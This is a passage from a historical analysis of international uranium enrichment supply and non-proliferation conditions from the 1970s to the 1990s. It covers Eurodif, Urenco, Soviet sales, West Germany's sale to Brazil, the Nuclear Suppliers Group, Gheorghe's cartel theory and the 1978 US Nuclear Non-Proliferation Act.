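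Eurodif's apparent aim, according to SIPRI, was an enrichment capacity "under French control". France gave its partners fuel and a share in the business, whereas Urenco's partners had pooled their technology. Eurodif was therefore better at keeping the enrichment process secret, but it depended more on the export policy of one government, France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

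In early 1975 Urenco quoted a price of about $100 per SWU, more than twice the American price, and Eurodif announced a similar figure for outside customers at the end of 1976. At the 1975 prices, enriching a reactor's yearly reload would cost about $4.9 million in the United States and $11.6 million at Urenco. Several of the governments that accepted this difference had refused to build a joint plant with France in 1957, when European fuel looked likely to cost more than twice as much as American. In the 1970s they wanted a supplier that Washington did not control. Avoiding inspection cannot have been their main reason, since Euratom inspected their civil material whoever had enriched it. American decisions were making the need for an independent supplier more urgent.

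### The offer to share diffusion technology

In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology in return for influence over new plants, as some of its officials had recommended in 1955. A British minister told Parliament in October that Washington had proposed exploratory talks with Britain, the European Communities and their members, Canada, Australia and Japan (Hansard, 1971). The head of France's CEA had already visited the United States in April to explore cooperation on enrichment, according to the catalogue entry for the History and Public Policy Program's *MAE Cable on US-France cooperation for uranium enrichment* (1971).

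Neff and Jacoby explain that the United States wanted multinational plants partly because it worried about the spread of centrifuges. But its terms made Europeans suspect a commercial purpose, because Washington wanted to protect American sales of components for any new plant and keep access to all markets for its own enrichment. Europeans also thought they might teach the Americans more than they learned in return. The United States dropped the idea because its officials could not agree on policy.

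The offer came too late to win much in return. In 1955 the Six had no enrichment technology of their own except what France might develop. By 1971 the Urenco partners had working centrifuges, France had run a full diffusion plant for several years, and the Soviet Union had agreed to sell fuel.

### The closed order book

In 1973 the Commission forecast that American nuclear capacity would grow to 1.2 million megawatts by 2000 and might require eleven new enrichment plants. It was already expanding its three existing plants from about 17 million to 27 million SWU a year, but it wanted private companies to build the new ones.

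In 1973 the Commission replaced its flexible contracts with long-term fixed commitments to make demand more predictable. Customers now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, because a new enrichment plant took about that long to build. They then had to specify their needs on a rolling ten-year schedule and pay heavy penalties if they cancelled. In return they paid $36 per SWU, while customers with the old contracts paid $38.50. The Commission also stopped guaranteeing a maximum price.

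At about the same time, the United States weakened its promises to governments. Its agreements for cooperation had previously committed it to supply fuel. John Flaherty, another Commission official, told Congress in June 1973 that the agreements now set only an upper limit on supply, and that the commitment came with each contract. The United States had offered assured supply in 1956 to persuade buyers to choose its reactors, but it now asked buyers to commit first.

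In March 1974 the Commission's office in Brussels reported little European interest in the new contracts, partly because utilities hoped to buy from Eurodif or Urenco. At the end of May it expected requests for only seven reactors. By 30 June, the deadline for reactors starting up before mid-1982, Western European customers had submitted 33 requests. The GAO could not fully explain the rush, but it cited delays at Urenco and France's decision to build more reactors after the oil crisis. Utilities also had reason to order early and generously, because a reactor without fuel would cost them far more than an unnecessary enrichment contract.

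The Commission suspended new contracts on 9 June 1974. It could enrich uranium for about 290,000 megawatts of reactors, or 320,000 if it used more natural uranium and less separative work for each kilogram of fuel. It had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts, and by the end of June it had requests for another 91,000, including 75,000 from abroad.

Washington made exceptions for political reasons. Nixon had promised fuel to Egypt and Israel during a trip to the Middle East in June, and had made a similar commitment to Iran in May. The Commission signed provisional contracts with all three during the suspension. It then had to choose among the waiting customers. Keeping to the order of application would have given Japan 25 firm contracts and Western Europe only one, so after consulting the State Department the Commission moved five from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain.

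In August it gave firm contracts to all 15 waiting American reactors and 33 foreign ones. It offered 45 others contracts that would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as fuel, which would free some enrichment capacity. Nixon promised to honour these "in any event". Customers signed 27 of the conditional contracts and had terminated 25 of them by the end of 1977. The other two, both South Korean, became firm.

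The Commission expected private companies to serve everyone else, but they did not build the plants. The leading candidate was Uranium Enrichment Associates, a group headed by the engineering company Bechtel. It planned a diffusion plant of 9 million SWU a year for nearly $3 billion, with foreign investors but no foreign access to secret technology, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Two of the group's three original companies withdrew, mainly for financial reasons. Slower growth in nuclear power made such an investment less attractive, and after India's nuclear test in 1974 officials began to doubt the idea of a private enrichment industry. The government decided to build more capacity itself, and in 1977 President Carter chose centrifuges for it. The Department of Energy abandoned the centrifuge plant in the 1980s after spending about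 $2.8 billion.

Europeans had begun turning to other suppliers before the United States closed its order book. The Urenco partners signed their treaty four years before the suspension, France made its Soviet contract three years before it, and Eurodif existed as a company in 1973. European utilities were already holding out for these suppliers in March 1974, before the suspension. Montange's claim that the closed order book forced foreign governments to develop competing plants is therefore too strong.

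American decisions probably did more to increase the competitors' sales than to bring them into the market. The 1973 terms gave utilities a reason to look elsewhere while Eurodif was seeking customers, and the suspension left new foreign buyers with little choice but to do the same. According to an American government paper in the Ford Library, an earlier announcement from Washington led to a rapid expansion of Urenco's plans and to the French decision to build. The paper forecast that these plants would take a significant share of the European market. The oil crisis also helped the competitors by making nuclear power more attractive everywhere, so the effect of American policy is hard to isolate.

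Competitors raised B in the inequality A − c ≥ B by offering buyers another source of fuel. When the United States closed its order book, it removed A for new customers, because it could not attach conditions to fuel it would not sell. It kept its leverage over customers with existing contracts, some of which ran for decades.

### Market shares in the 1970s

In May 1977 Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that two-thirds of the uranium fuelling Western European nuclear plants was enriched in the Soviet Union, because the Soviets charged less. Senator John Glenn replied that this shocked him, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Soviets’ $200M nuclear business* (1977). By contrast, the CIA's *Nuclear Energy*, from about the same year, estimated that the United States operated almost all the world's enrichment capacity, but this estimate must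 leave out the Soviet plants.

| Date and source | United States | Soviet Union | Urenco and Eurodif |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1973, Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Almost the only supplier to the non-communist world so far | One signed sale to the West | Small Urenco pilot plants; Eurodif plant still a proposal |
| 1975, GAO | Contracts for 273,000 megawatts of reactors, including 68,000 abroad | Offers to Western Europe and Japan | Plants planned |
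| January 1977, Levin and Blumkin | Much the larger of the two current suppliers | 23.5 million SWU sold to nine Western European countries | 14.9 million SWU sold to non-members for later delivery |
| May 1977, Press | No figure | Two-thirds of the uranium fuelling Western European plants | No figure |
| About 1977, CIA | Almost all capacity, falling below 70% by the mid-1980s | No figure | Most new capacity to be in Western Europe |
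| February 1979, Neff and Jacoby | About 90% of demand outside the centrally planned economies | About to supply Western Europe on a scale similar to the American one | Urenco delivering since 1976; Eurodif to start in 1979 |

Nye's two-thirds and Neff and Jacoby's 90% can both be roughly right, because Nye was describing only Western Europe. Neff and Jacoby's figure is the American share of a wider market that included the United States, which had three-quarters of the reactor capacity under American contract in 1974. If the Soviet Union supplied nearly all of the remaining 10% and sold it only in Western Europe, it would have supplied about two-thirds of Western Europe's enrichment if the region used about 15% of the total.

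Nye's figure is hard to confirm. He valued the Soviet business at about $200 million, which even at $100 per SWU would be 2 million SWU. Levin and Blumkin expected the Soviet Union to have only about 0.8 million SWU available for export in 1977. Nye's sum may have covered several years, or outsiders may have underestimated Soviet sales. Long-term contracts also show a stronger American position than his figure suggests. The United States had committed 30.9 million SWU to Euratom countries by June 1973, while Soviet contracts with Euratom members, including Britain, came to 15.9 million by the end of 1976. The safest conclusion is that the Soviet Union had become a major supplier to Western Europe by 1977, and perhaps the largest for a time, while most of the world's reactors still depended on American enrichment.

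Buyers gained further freedom because almost everyone had overestimated demand. Italy's quarter share in Eurodif could have fueled 23,000 megawatts of reactors, but Italy expected to have no more than 4,000 in the early to mid-1980s. It could stockpile the surplus or sell it. Neff and Jacoby found that many utilities in industrial countries already held enough fuel for one or two years or more, and that a country could often go several years without new enrichment before its electricity supply suffered. A cutoff would therefore take effect slowly and leave the buyer time to find another seller. By 1985 enrichers could offer the non-communist world 41.5 million SWU a year, nearly twice what it needed.

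### Article III(2) and fuel for Euratom

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged most of the new sellers to require inspection. In Article III(2), each member promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment for making or using it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. This duty covered enrichment even though toll customers owned their uranium throughout, because the enriched product counted as nuclear material. The duty applied to exports to all states without nuclear weapons, including those outside the treaty.

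The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1970. A buyer that moved from American to Soviet fuel would therefore still face IAEA inspection, provided that the Soviet Union kept its promise. Article III(2) did not require the Soviet Union to demand inspection for France's own purchase, because France had nuclear weapons.

The rule soon caused trouble for the United States itself. The treaty set a timetable for inspection agreements, which governments understood to require exporters to comply by 1 March 1972. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons planned to negotiate with the IAEA as a group, but they did not begin until September 1971 because they disagreed about how intrusive the inspections should be and how to treat France. That July, the American commission had warned Euratom's supply agency that it might have to suspend deliveries.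 The warning caused unease and may have encouraged Euratom to start negotiating, though the records do not confirm that it did.

Soviet officials also indicated that they might complain publicly if American deliveries continued after the deadline, and might use the threat of a fuel cut-off to speed up ratification. The Soviet Union had just become a rival seller of enrichment, but it was asking for stricter enforcement of safeguards.

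In December 1971 Pollack and Hillenbrand, two State Department officials, recommended continuing to supply Euratom under a "rule of reason". In *U.S Policy for Implementing Article III of the NPT*, they pointed out that Secretary of State William Rogers had promised this approach to the Senate in 1969. They expected Euratom and the IAEA to agree on a text by June 1972. They argued that stopping the fuel would help the treaty's opponents, especially in West Germany, and would look like an attempt to force Euratom into terms it did not want. Under Secretary of State Alexis Johnson approved the policy on 7 December, assuming that the Commission agreed and that Congress would not object.

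The interim lasted much longer than they expected. Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement in 1973, but it took effect only in 1977. The United States kept selling in the meantime. In August 1973 Congress approved the Commission's request for a higher limit on transfers to Euratom, enough to fuel 35,000 megawatts of reactors. Levin and Blumkin list Soviet deliveries to West Germany and Italy starting in 1976, so the Soviet Union probably also supplied Euratom before the agreement took effect.

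Washington made this choice when it had more market power over Euratom than it would ever have again. The Soviet Union had just made its first Western sale, Urenco had no commercial plant, and Eurodif was not yet a company. But American officials thought that threatening to withhold fuel would damage the treaty they wanted to enforce. Euratom's own inspectors continued to check the material while Washington allowed time for international inspection to be added. The United States had made a similar concession in 1958, when it let Euratom inspect itself to support European integration.

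Under the final agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verified their work. SIPRI notes that other countries saw this as close to self-inspection. Still, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons accepted a second inspectorate and full-scope safeguards when they could buy enrichment from the Soviet Union and had ordered it from European plants. Dependence on American fuel alone does not explain this well, because the new suppliers should have weakened that dependence. The treaty is a better explanation, because these governments had agreed to it as part of a wider political settlement and changing their fuel supplier did not release them from it.

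### What the new sellers asked for

The Soviet Union, Urenco and Eurodif mostly sold to countries that had signed or joined the treaty. Levin and Blumkin list contracts with outside buyers totaling 38.5 million SWU. Spain and Brazil, which had no nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty, account for 7.1 million SWU, or about 18%. France, which had nuclear weapons, accounts for another 9%. States did not rush to look for fuel without inspection, although a state that wanted to avoid inspection altogether might have preferred a natural-uranium reactor, as Israel had.

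The suppliers still differed in what they let buyers do with spent fuel. The United States generally reserved the right to approve reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium. The Soviet Union made its socialist allies return their spent fuel, so they could not keep the plutonium in it, but it did not require this of Western European customers. SIPRI does not say whether Soviet contracts with those customers limited reprocessing in other ways. If they did not, a Western European utility that switched from American to Soviet supply was still subject to inspections but had more freedom over its plutonium.

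Switching to a new enricher did not always free a toll customer from older conditions, because the country that had mined the customer's uranium could also set terms. Nye testified that some of the uranium enriched in the Soviet Union originated in the United States or was stored there. From December 1976 Canada required new customers without nuclear weapons to join the treaty or accept full-scope safeguards, and it wanted a veto over reprocessing. Since Canada was one of the world's largest uranium exporters, a utility could buy Soviet enrichment and still have to meet Canada's conditions.

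France was the seller most likely to offer laxer inspection terms, because Article III(2) did not bind it. It would not join the Zangger Committee, in which exporters agreed how to apply that article, because the committee was tied to the treaty. According to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 14-15 from FCO 66751* (2023), a summary of a British diplomatic file, the United States therefore sought a separate understanding that would put all nuclear exports under IAEA safeguards, whether or not the buyer had joined the treaty. Eurodif's fuel contracts give little sign that France used laxer inspection to win customers. Its outside buyers were Japan, Switzerland and West Germany, all of which accepted inspection anyway. South Africa, which had also stayed outside the treaty, said in early 1977 that it was nearly ready to sign contracts for a planned plant, but had reported no sales.

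American officials worried more about the new suppliers' technology than about their fuel. A customer with its own enrichment plant could eventually stop buying from suppliers that required inspections. The paper in the Ford Library predicted that safeguards on foreign enrichment technologies would probably be less effective than those the United States would have required. West Germany's 1975 agreement to sell Brazil an enrichment plant, along with reactors and reprocessing technology, gave officials a reason to expect weaker safeguards.

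## West Germany's sale to Brazil and the suppliers' cartel, 1975–1992

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight large reactors, along with plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The United States exported neither kind of plant and tried unsuccessfully to prevent the sale. But by then the main exporters had begun to agree on common conditions. In 1992 they adopted a broader inspection requirement than the United States had imposed when it was the only large seller of enriched uranium.

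American policy had changed after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from its Canadian-built reactor. Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, notes that the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor and that an American company had helped design India's reprocessing plant. Suppliers had trusted promises of peaceful use, but India called the explosion peaceful, which showed that such a promise might not rule out building a nuclear explosive.

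### Brazil's search for suppliers

Brazil bought its first power reactor, Angra I, from the American company Westinghouse in 1971 and expected to buy the reactor's fuel from the US Atomic Energy Commission. It also asked for American help with enrichment and reprocessing, but Washington refused. Brazil's military government had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted to keep the option of building a nuclear explosive, according to *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor 2020), which uses Brazilian and American records.

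Brazil imported almost all its oil, so the price rise of late 1973 made nuclear power look more attractive. The government planned eight reactors by 1990 and wanted to make their fuel at home. In February 1974 it approached France and West Germany. That August the Commission, having stopped taking new orders, announced that it could not honour its commitment to fuel Brazil's future reactors.

The contracts allowed for this, but the Brazilians were offended, especially because Washington had not suspended similar contracts with Egypt and Israel. In November an American delegation came to express concern about Brazil's nuclear intentions. Brazilian officials answered that they could not give up making their own fuel when the United States thought it legitimate to suspend supplies.

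Brazil had wanted enrichment technology for years, and its talks in Europe were already six months old when the fuel announcement came. The announcement strengthened the Brazilians who argued for independence and weakened any American counter-offer. American officials told Brazil they would find the fuel somehow, but nobody in Washington could guarantee it. The Brazilians also noticed that their talks with West Germany made the Americans more attentive.

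The rival offers differed most in what Brazil could do for itself afterwards. France offered reactors with fuel from Eurodif, but would not sell its diffusion technology. In early 1975 the American company Bechtel proposed reactors and an enrichment plant, but the State Department then explained that it would permit no transfer of enrichment technology. West Germany was willing to transfer technology for the whole fuel cycle. In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) considers this a central advantage of the West German bid.

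The reactors themselves were less distinctive. According to Gall (1976), the German company Siemens had developed their basic design under a Westinghouse licence. Westinghouse suspended the licence in 1970, after Siemens and another company formed Kraftwerk Union to compete with it abroad.

West Germany needed the order. According to GAO's *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977), Kraftwerk Union lost DM 47 million in 1975, and industry sources claimed that German manufacturers needed eight reactor orders a year to use their capacity, as many as Brazil was promising over 15 years. Bandarra puts the contract at about DM 12 billion, the largest single export in German history, and reports that the government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs. Meanwhile, American companies' share of nuclear export orders fell from 85% through 1972 to 42% over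 the next three years.

### What Brazil received and accepted

Brazil wanted centrifuges but got the jet nozzle, an unproven process developed at Karlsruhe. It sends uranium hexafluoride, diluted with a light gas, along a curved path, where centrifugal force separates the heavier molecules from the lighter ones. The process used enormous amounts of electricity. Peter Hermes, who led the West German negotiators, thought this inefficiency would make it difficult to misuse for weapons, but South Africa later adapted the same technology to make weapon-grade uranium.

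It is unclear how much American pressure contributed to the change. Patti and Spektor credit it with making Bonn withdraw the centrifuges, but they also report that West German officials had decided against exporting them by May 1974, before Washington knew of the talks. The officials did not tell the Brazilians at once, perhaps because they feared losing the contract. Bandarra attributes the change to a veto by Britain and the Netherlands, West Germany's partners in Urenco, and to Hermes's worries about weapons. American pressure probably reinforced a decision that Bonn would have had to make anyway.

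Brazil promised not to use West German assistance for any nuclear explosive and accepted IAEA inspection of everything it received and of any plant it later built with the transferred technology. West German officials argued that inspecting these later plants closed a loophole in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's duties would continue after the agreement ended, and it needed West German consent to pass sensitive items to anyone else. West Germany kept no right to send its own inspectors if the IAEA's inspections stopped.

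Brazil therefore did not choose West Germany in order to escape inspection. GAO noted in 1977 that the United States was itself cooperating with ten countries outside the treaty without requiring them to open their whole nuclear programmes. The Americans and West Germans disagreed mainly about whether inspection was enough protection once a country owned these plants.

Fred Iklé, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained the American view to the West German ambassador in March 1975. The State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records his doubts about the number of IAEA inspectors and their ability to check a complex reprocessing plant. He also questioned why Brazil needed one, since the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation.

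Brazil could still build uninspected facilities if it used no German technology. Its armed forces ran a separate nuclear programme, which the government officially revealed in the late 1980s. Perosa Junior's *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel* links the programme's origins to the change in American policy under President Ford, which Brazil's rulers saw as interference. If that link is right, American pressure may have encouraged the kind of activity it was meant to prevent.

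### Four buyers under American pressure

At about the same time, France agreed to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan, and Taiwan acquired an option on a third. The United States first pressed France and West Germany to cancel their sales. When they resisted, it pressed the buyers instead.

| Buyer | Plants it sought | Response to American pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
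| South Korea | French reprocessing plant | Began to back down in January 1976 | Cancelled |
| Taiwan | Option on a French reprocessing plant | Gave way | Cancelled |
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant | Refused | France stopped helping after 1978 |
| Brazil | West German enrichment and reprocessing plants | Refused | Contract survived, but work went slowly |

SIPRI attributes the difference to South Korea's and Taiwan's heavy dependence on the United States for their defence. Pakistan and Brazil also had defence treaties with the United States in the 1950s, so a formal alliance was not enough. The outcome probably depended on whether a government thought it could survive a serious quarrel with the Americans.

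Dependence on American fuel explains the pattern less well, because Brazil had contracted to run its first reactor, Angra I, on American uranium and still refused to give way. The threat to withhold fuel was also weak, because Angra I was not yet running and the United States had already told Brazil that it might be unable to supply later reactors.

South Korea is harder to interpret because the United States made several threats at once. According to Gheorghe, it threatened to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. At American urging, Canada threatened to withhold its own reactors. France agreed to withdraw from the sale if compensated. South Korea stood to lose its nuclear power programme as well as American goodwill, so the case does not prove that military protection alone was decisive.

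American protection also helps to explain why South Korea wanted the plant. In 1969 President Nixon announced that allies would have to do more for their own defence, and South Korea began looking for the means to build a nuclear weapon quickly. The weakness of the American commitment worried South Korea's leaders, but the commitment was still too valuable for them to give up.

Taiwan had already accepted unusual limits on its plutonium. The National Security Council's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974) names Taiwan as a country Washington should dissuade from accumulating more plutonium than it needed. Britain was to reprocess Taiwanese fuel, and the United States had arranged to store the plutonium.

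Washington had means of pressure besides fuel and protection. In the late 1960s, West German officials offered Brazil a secret centrifuge plant. Brazil's chief nuclear negotiator, Paulo Nogueira Batista, later said Brazil declined because the United States threatened to block a World Bank loan for hydroelectric dams. This is one participant's account, but it suggests Brazil could give way when it stood to lose something it needed soon.

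By 1975 the American government was also divided. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, valued Brazil as an ally against communism and preferred to accommodate its ambitions, so Washington did not use all its leverage against Brazil. President Carter took a harder line from 1977, but by then Brazil had had its contract for a year and a half. Shortly before Carter visited Brazil, the CIA's *Brazil* reported that West Germany and Brazil were still committed to the sale despite serious difficulties in the Brazilian programme.

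Pakistan did not give way to US threats either, but it lost the plant when the United States got France to change its policy. In 1978 France proposed a modified plant that would not separate pure plutonium. Pakistan was not interested, and French assistance eventually stopped.

### The London talks

In March 1974, before India's test, the National Security Council's plan recommended consulting other exporters about limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology. It argued that equal terms "could prevent some potentially substantial losses" of American sales. India's test made the proposal urgent, but the United States already had commercial as well as security reasons to want common rules.

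The talks began in London in 1975 among the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, Japan, France and the Soviet Union. France and the Soviet Union had not been among the five suppliers that sought a common front in 1958 and 1959. The seven agreed on guidelines in January 1976. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland joined later, and the members published the guidelines in 1978. The members became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

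Each government undertook to follow the same main rules:

- exports would go only to buyers that accepted IAEA inspection of them;
- buyers could not use them for any nuclear explosion, even one they called peaceful;
- buyers had to protect nuclear material against theft;
- sellers would show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- buyers needed the seller's consent to pass on sensitive items.

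The guidelines were voluntary, and suppliers could disagree about what "restraint" required. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted tight limits on sensitive technology, while France, West Germany and Japan resisted. During the talks, the United States tried again to stop the sales to Brazil and Pakistan, but failed. France announced in 1976 that it would not export more reprocessing plants, and West Germany made a similar promise about sensitive technology in June 1977, but both exempted their existing contracts. West German officials said that the guidelines confirmed the terms of the Brazilian sale.

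Canada required full-scope safeguards, but the suppliers' cartel did not, so a buyer could still import a reactor from another supplier while keeping its other facilities closed to inspectors.

Sellers also continued to compete on the conditions they attached to sales. Romania wanted hot cells, shielded rooms in which it could separate plutonium from spent fuel. It negotiated with an American company but bought the cells from a French one in 1978, two years after the American and French governments had adopted the guidelines. Gheorghe reports that the French company offered a better price and less intrusive inspection. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract plutonium in 1985.

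The members closed the largest gap after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had a secret weapons programme built partly with foreign technology. In 1992, under American pressure, the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. It also extended its controls to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. By then buyers had several sources of enriched uranium, including Russia, but no member of the group could offer them a new supply arrangement without full-scope inspection.

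Brazil's full-scope agreement took effect in March 1994. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Brazil concluded it with Argentina, the IAEA and an inspection agency that the two countries had set up. The suppliers' rule gave Brazil a commercial reason to agree. But the joint agency suggests that the two neighbours also wanted to reassure each other, a motive that neither the American fuel monopoly nor the suppliers' cartel explains.

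### Why a cartel can replace a monopoly

The inequality A − c ≥ B shows what a supplier cartel changes. In the earlier invented example, a buyer valued the American offer at 100 without inspection and 90 with it, so the buyer would leave for a new seller whose inspection-free offer was worth 95.

Suppose the new seller demands the same inspection. Its offer is now worth only 85, so the buyer stays with the United States. If both sellers keep raising their demands together, inspection reduces the value of both offers equally and does not affect the choice between them. The cartel thus restores the monopolist's leverage, because the buyer will refuse only when the burden of inspection exceeds 30 and its old alternative, worth 70, becomes the better option.

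The sellers can still compete on price, reliability and credit, which makes the arrangement easier to accept than a price-fixing cartel. But each seller can win a customer by quietly dropping the common condition, and one large supplier outside the group can undo the agreement even if ten others keep to it. Sellers therefore need to know what the others are offering, and some government has to penalize cheating.

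The suppliers treated enrichment and reprocessing plants differently from reactors because a cartel has no leverage over a buyer that can enrich and reprocess fuel itself. A country that buys a reactor usually becomes a customer for fuel, but it may stop being one if it also buys an enrichment plant.

### Gheorghe's theory

Gheorghe uses competition among sellers to explain why few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the 1970s. Buyers that want a weapon play suppliers off against one another to get better technology, lower prices and looser conditions. The great powers, which she calls "thwarters", try to stop this by organising a cartel. Their success depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single great power can impose rules on everyone. Two can cooperate if their rivalry is mild, while several rivals will struggle to agree and be tempted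 to undercut one another.

To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages. She then compared the number of active suppliers and new transfers with the spread of weapons.

| Period | Great powers | Nuclear market | Newly nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Little control over sales | Seven |
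| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Suppliers' cartel | Two |
| 1991–2014 | One | Stronger cartel | One, while South Africa gave up its weapons |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, as the theory predicts. The numbers of nuclear-armed states also fall from period to period, but they are much less conclusive because so few countries are involved. The seven in the first period include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe does not count among the states whose weapons programmes drew on the nuclear market. Without them, the figures for the three periods are five, two and one. India's test came only months before the dividing line, and counting India in the second period would make the figures four, three and one.

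Gheorghe's case studies give evidence of how buyers bargained. India obtained help from Western suppliers while hinting at Soviet offers, South Korea met a coordinated refusal, and Romania could no longer get what it needed after the cartel tightened. At least one detail of the Indian case is doubtful, since Gheorghe writes that India signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1955, but the US government's list from June 1958 contains no such agreement.

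She also calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers could choose four to bid against one another in 210 ways. That number greatly exaggerates the benefit of extra sellers. A buyer trying to avoid inspection needs only one seller with an acceptable product and looser conditions, and adding nine competitors as strict as the first seller would not help.

The theory predicts that in a world with several rival great powers, the cartel will be weaker and the number of nuclear-armed states will rise sharply. In 2019 Gheorghe saw early signs of this in China's nuclear sales to Pakistan and in the suppliers' failure to agree on whether to admit India and Pakistan to their group.

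Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, finds the theory useful but thinks simpler explanations fit the same history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, regional bans on nuclear weapons and other agreements accumulated over these decades and could have slowed the spread of weapons whatever the balance of power. Exporters also did not fully understand in the 1950s which technologies were dangerous to share, and may have learned this from India's test.

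Soviet policy supports Early's second explanation. The Soviet Union helped China build an enrichment plant, ended its nuclear assistance in 1959 and, according to SIPRI, exported no more enrichment technology. A bad experience with one customer seems to have been enough to make it cautious, while its rivalry with the United States was still intense and 16 years before the two countries formed a cartel.

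If suppliers have learned a lasting lesson, they should remain careful even as great-power rivalry grows, but if Gheorghe is right, that rivalry should make them sell sensitive technology again. By Early's estimate, the following 10 to 20 years would test these explanations, so a fair verdict should be possible in the 2030s.

Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* keeps the article's main argument and three periods, according to the bookseller Woodslane. It calls the great powers "regulators" and adds examples, including China, Israel, Brazil and Iraq. The book counts more than thirty states that sought the bomb, while the article counted 24 that had sought weapons or the ability to make them quickly. Woodslane's description gives no sign that she has changed her prediction. It presents Brazil as a latecomer blocked by disciplined suppliers. This is only partly convincing, because the suppliers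 denied Brazil centrifuges but West Germany sold it enrichment and reprocessing technology in the year the London talks began.

### One seller or many

Gheorghe's account conflicts with the argument that buyers accepted inspection because the United States had a monopoly. She writes that the nuclear market has hardly ever had a single seller. She considers the years before 1975 the most competitive and least controlled, but according to the monopoly argument, Washington had the most power in those years.

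Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts. Gheorghe's data cover reactors and fuel-cycle plants but leave out sales of nuclear material, including the enriched uranium that the United States monopolized. Her description fits India and Israel, which bought natural-uranium reactors on easy terms, while the monopoly argument fits a European utility that had already chosen a light-water reactor. Neither describes the whole market, because a government could often choose between the two kinds of reactor.

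The monopoly argument predicts that conditions would loosen after 1975, as Urenco, Eurodif and the Soviet Union began to sell enriched uranium, whereas a cartel theory allows them to tighten if the new sellers join. Conditions did tighten, first in the 1976 guidelines and then with the full-scope requirement of 1992. The later record therefore supports Gheorghe on the importance of agreement among suppliers, although it does not show that the balance of power caused that agreement.

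## Withholding fuel: India's Tarapur reactors and Euratom after the 1978 Act

A supplier should have the most leverage over customers whose existing reactors need its fuel. In 1978 the US Congress told such customers to accept stricter conditions or lose their supply. India refused, and the United States eventually asked France to fuel the Tarapur reactors instead. Euratom, whose members without nuclear weapons already had full-scope safeguards, resisted a different condition for more than 17 years and then accepted a mild version.

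### What the Act required

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law in March 1978. According to SIPRI, most of its conditions matched the suppliers' guidelines, but some went further. A buyer without nuclear weapons had to accept full-scope safeguards, which the guidelines did not require until 1992. The buyer also needed American consent to pass on anything the United States had supplied, or to reprocess spent fuel that came from American uranium or an American reactor.

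These conditions applied to existing customers as well as new ones. The United States had 22 agreements for cooperation at the time, and the Act ordered the government to renegotiate most of them, according to the reference article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*. The full-scope requirement took effect on 10 September 1979 for new licence applications and on 10 March 1980 for first shipments under older ones. After that, the president could authorise an export without full-scope safeguards only if he found that refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger American security. Congress could overturn his decision by a vote of both chambers.

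In return, the Act promised "a reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries whose policies helped prevent proliferation. Carter had already decided to expand American enrichment, partly to give customers less reason to reprocess their own fuel. The Act also proposed an international fuel authority, which would serve only countries that accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under national control. In the inequality A − c ≥ B, Congress was trying to raise A for governments that complied and take it away from those that refused. Customers had reason to doubt the promise, because the United States had stopped taking enrichment orders only four years earlier.

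### India's exclusive contract

The Tarapur power station, about 100 km north of Bombay, had two American boiling-water reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints the 1963 agreement that governed them. India promised to buy all the station's enriched uranium from the US Atomic Energy Commission, and to run the station only on that uranium and plutonium made from it. India could keep only a full load of fuel plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation.

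On paper, the exclusive clause made India heavily dependent on the United States, but it also committed the United States to sell India this fuel for 30 years, up to a net total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235. India also stated in the agreement that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because they would use American fuel, a position the United States disputed in the same article. If the fuel stopped, India could therefore argue that it no longer had to admit inspectors.

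The IAEA took over the inspections in January 1971 under an agreement that would expire with the 1963 one in October 1993. India could reprocess the spent fuel in its own plant if both governments agreed that safeguards would work there.

Tarapur was a small part of India's nuclear programme. The article *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* counts 15 major facilities in operation or under construction, of which the United States had supplied one. Twelve were closed to the IAEA. Under the 1978 Act, India therefore had to open those twelve to inspectors to keep receiving American fuel for one power station. India answered that the superpowers should first ban nuclear tests, accept full-scope safeguards themselves and take significant steps towards disarmament.

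### The licensing disputes, 1978–1980

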